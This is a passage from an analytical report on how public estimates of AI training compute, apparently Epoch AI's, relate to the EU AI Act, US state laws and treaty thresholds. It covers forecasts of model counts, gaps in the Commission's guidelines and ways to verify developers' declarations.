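| Chip-hours, if disclosed | 8.4 million H100-hours, implying 20% utilization if the true rate was 40% |
| Company spending | About $8 million more than the reported run needed, at $2 per H100-hour |

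A utilization of 20% is low, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 18–21% for a real training run. The developer could also avoid the question by withholding its chip-hours, as most developers do. The extra $8 million would be 4% of what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, and experiments could easily account for it.

If a model scores higher than its reported compute would predict, the developer may have underreported the compute or trained the model more efficiently, and an outsider can't tell which from the scores alone. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-V2 from benchmark scores was 4.6 times the compute calculated from DeepSeek's reported token count. Better training methods are the likely explanation, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek misreported anything.

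Outside evidence can catch a tenfold understatement much more easily than a twofold one, although a twofold one is enough to move this model from above 10^25 FLOP to below it. If the developer falsely reported only 2 trillion tokens, the benchmark estimate would be about ten times the reported compute, which is twice the largest error expected from Epoch's test. Any accurate figure for chip-hours would also imply a utilization of 4%.

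## What the estimates can do for regulation and international agreements

Understating training compute by a factor of two matters because several laws now impose duties above a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their laws on frontier AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, would set a much lower threshold.

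| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Draft treaty (November 2025) | Ban above 10^24, monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal only |

The US federal government also used the 10^26 threshold, in a 2023 executive order and in export rules known as the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Trump administration dropped both in 2025. In Europe, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

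A model above the European threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

### How officials have used Epoch's data

The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Epoch for the claim that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. The claim is reasonable, since that much compute would cost about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

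The Commission's research centre also published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the threshold should work. It takes growth rates, a comparison of estimation methods and a forecast of model counts from Epoch's data, and recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. One of its four authors, Jaime Sevilla, co-founded Epoch, so the study isn't an independent endorsement of Epoch's figures.

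### Forecasting how many models will pass a threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, is the most detailed outside use of the database for this purpose. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because Epoch adds many models months after release. The forecast works as follows:

1. Assume that the total compute used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth of total training compute in Epoch's data, and 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply that gets three times the weight.
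2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Assign part of that to the year's largest run. In most years of Epoch's data this was 10–50% of training compute, and the forecast assumes more developers will compete at the top.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as before. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it.
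5. Count the models above each threshold.

Epoch AI made its own forecast a month later, using investment in computing clusters, chip prices and the length of training runs. The results, with those of Erben and colleagues, are:

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
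| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 | – | 2,007 |

The low and high figures are the bounds of 90% intervals in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, separate scenarios in Epoch's forecast, and the lowest and highest values across three dates for Erben and colleagues. All three forecasts use the same database, so the large differences in their ranges come from their methods. In Epoch's scenarios for 2030, the largest cluster costs between $30 billion and $1 trillion. Errors in past compute estimates add little uncertainty compared with that range.

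Errors in the compute estimates do have some effect on the forecasts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra makes up 37% of all the training compute that Kumar and Manning count for 2023, and its figure is based on benchmark scores and guesses about hardware. But with 4.1-fold annual growth, even if every estimate in the database were half the true value, each forecast count would be reached only about six months earlier than predicted.

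Missing models are a bigger problem. Kumar and Manning expect their median to be too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier, because small models seldom meet Epoch's notability criteria. Epoch AI says the true number of models above a low threshold such as 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projection. The assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models looks high, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A lower share would mean fewer models above each threshold, unless the starting total were raised to compensate.

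Epoch's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is hard to check because Epoch has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Its estimates put Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 above that level, along with GPT-4.5, whose estimate Epoch raised from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But a low count could mean either that few such models exist or that their developers disclosed too little for an estimate.

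### Epoch's methods and the Commission's guidelines

In guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate training compute for the 10^25 threshold. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The result is close to Epoch's definition, with one important difference, synthetic data:

| Compute used for | Commission | Epoch |
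|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Training a model whose weights the developer reuses | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Counted, including discarded samples | Question left open |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Recomputing results to save memory | Not counted | Not counted in operation counting |

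Synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below it. Suppose the model then generated training text for itself and DeepSeek kept one sample in ten, the ratio in the Commission's example. Generating each kept token would take 20 FLOP per active parameter, because the nine discarded tokens count too, and training on it would take another six. About 230 billion kept tokens, equal to less than 1% of the pre-training data, would take the model over the threshold.

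Definitions can matter even more when a developer combines several models. If ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each became parts of one mixture-of-experts model, the combined model's training compute would be at least 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues had suggested counting only the largest model's compute, but acknowledged that developers could use this to hide compute.

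The guidelines allow providers to use the hardware method, 6ND for large dense models, or another method if it is accurate enough. Like Epoch's estimates, the guidelines do not adjust for numerical precision.

Regulators who use the hardware method have to make the same guesses as Epoch. One example in the Commission's guidelines is an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP, the level it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At 40% utilization, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22, below that level. Only the provider can replace the assumed utilization with a figure from its own logs.

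The guidelines also contain a mistake about when 6ND is safe to use. A footnote defines a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of its context length. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite compares the model's width, not its number of parameters, with one twelfth of the context length. At a context of 131,072 tokens, the threshold is about 11,000, and every modern language model has more parameters than that. Llama 3.1-405B would pass, although attention adds two thirds to its compute per token at that length. A provider that trained mostly on such long texts could follow the footnote and still report far too little compute.

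The Commission requires providers to estimate their compute to within 30%, in their own best judgement, and to document their assumptions. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true value should lie between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. Epoch's Confident label allows a threefold error either way. If the labels are accurate and the errors are log-normal, about 36% of Confident estimates and 17% of Likely ones would meet the Commission's standard.

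### What providers report and what the public sees

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Providers of all general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must also keep a record of the compute and time used for training and hand it over on request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

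Little of this will reach the public, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 52 of the Act does require it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. The Commission doesn't seem to have published one as of early December 2026, and even a complete list wouldn't have to include compute figures.

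An early official list could also differ from Epoch's for reasons unrelated to compute. The Act covers only models on the EU market, and providers of models released there before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to nearly every model on Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33. Readers could therefore conclude nothing about a model's training compute from its absence from the official list unless they knew why it was absent.

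### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a regulator needs a good estimate of the growth rate and a rough count of the models at each compute level. Errors in individual entries have little effect on either. The main question is how many models the regulator can examine. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If 165 models pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, there will be about four for each member of the safety unit. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would halve the number of models, but that number would keep growing.

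A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of models it covers steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But a moving threshold depends on the size of the largest run, which is the entry the database is least able to supply. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company had secretly trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be five times higher, at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could also exaggerate a run to raise the threshold above its other models, a kind of strategic disclosure that Erben and colleagues warn about.

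Parties to an agreement would therefore want confidential totals from developers and independent data on chip production. They would also need tests of what models can do, because models can become more capable without exceeding a compute limit. DeepSeek-V2 beat the 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with only about 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so a limit at that level meant to keep models less capable than GPT-4 would have failed within about a year.

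### Noticing a model that should have been declared

The Commission can classify a model itself if the provider fails to notify it. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to models it should consider classifying (*Recital 113* of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX). Epoch's list is well suited to identifying models for these alerts. An estimate within a factor of three to ten is good enough, because a wrong alert leads only to a question that the provider can answer from its records.

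However, to ask about every model with at least a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to start well below that threshold, at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Confident estimates and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Likely ones. Epoch's separate list of 22 models that it couldn't confirm were below the threshold would also help the regulator decide which models to ask about.

A party that wants to hide a training run can choose not to announce the model. This is a small gap in European law, which covers only models placed on the market, but it would defeat a treaty that limits training itself. Even for announced models, Epoch's estimates come after the training run, usually by months. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers know one to three weeks before pre-training begins that a model will pass the threshold, so they can declare the model before the run starts.

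Finding a secret run requires evidence about chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, that regulators keep a register of large clusters, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. Satellite images and power use could reveal clusters that nobody registered. How well these methods work depends on the size of the run:

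| Training run (FLOP) | H100s to finish in 30 days | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 97,500 | 141 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^25 | 9,750 | 14 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 975 | 1.4 megawatts | $1.4 million |

These figures assume 40% utilization, 1,450 watts per chip and $2 per chip-hour. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could perform about 10^26 FLOP of training in a month, but a developer could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in the same time on a tenth as many chips. A developer could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year with only about 80 H100s, or ten ordinary servers. Satellites would not detect those servers, so enforcing a limit that low would require tracking the chips themselves.

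### Testing a declaration

Suppose a party declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25. A true total just over 11% higher would break the limit, so Epoch's threefold band is too wide to check this declaration. Even the Commission's 30% margin is too wide, and an agreement that adopted it would have to treat any declaration above 7.7 × 10^24 as a possible breach.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two compute estimates, one based on hardware and one on parameters, and that regulators investigate if they disagree. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that halved only its reported token count would therefore create a gap no larger than an honest one. If it also halved its reported chip-hours, the two estimates would match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that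 comparing a provider's own numbers can't detect fraud.

Records from a cloud company are better evidence because the developer doesn't write them. They show how many chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and how long the customer used them. But they give only an upper limit on the compute used in any one run, and a developer could split a run among several cloud companies. Some developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so the records would come from the company under investigation. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would find it hard to get their records without help from other governments.

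Rivals who signed a treaty would need evidence that neither could forge. Erben and colleagues describe one proposal in which each chip would log its own activity, and inspectors would check the logs and track chips from the factory. The technology isn't ready, and every major chipmaker and government would have to take part. Until then, inspectors would have to compare training logs, power records and billing data on site. Public estimates could help them choose which declarations to inspect, particularly if a model performed far better than its declared compute would suggest.

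### The case for and against relying on public estimates

The best argument for public estimates is that no government or developer controls them. Parties to an agreement could start from the same published figures and dispute particular assumptions, without revealing what their intelligence agencies know. Outsiders also have few other ways to question the AI Office. If its reports stay secret and its list leaves out a model that Epoch puts at 10^26 FLOP, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask why.

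Relying on Epoch's estimates for enforcement would be unfair to open developers. Anyone can calculate the compute behind Llama 3.1-405B, because Meta published the inputs, while a closed developer can dispute any figure for its own model. If public estimates had legal consequences, more developers would probably stop publishing token counts, and the estimates would get worse. Officials could also mistake agreement between sources for independent confirmation, because the Commission's cost figure, its research centre's study and the main outside forecast all use Epoch's data.

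Developers could instead have an incentive to disclose if the law put the burden of proof on them. Once a public estimate exceeded a set level, the developer would have to show the regulator its training records or accept the stricter rules. A developer whose model was actually below the threshold could then easily avoid an inquiry by publishing the parameter and token counts.
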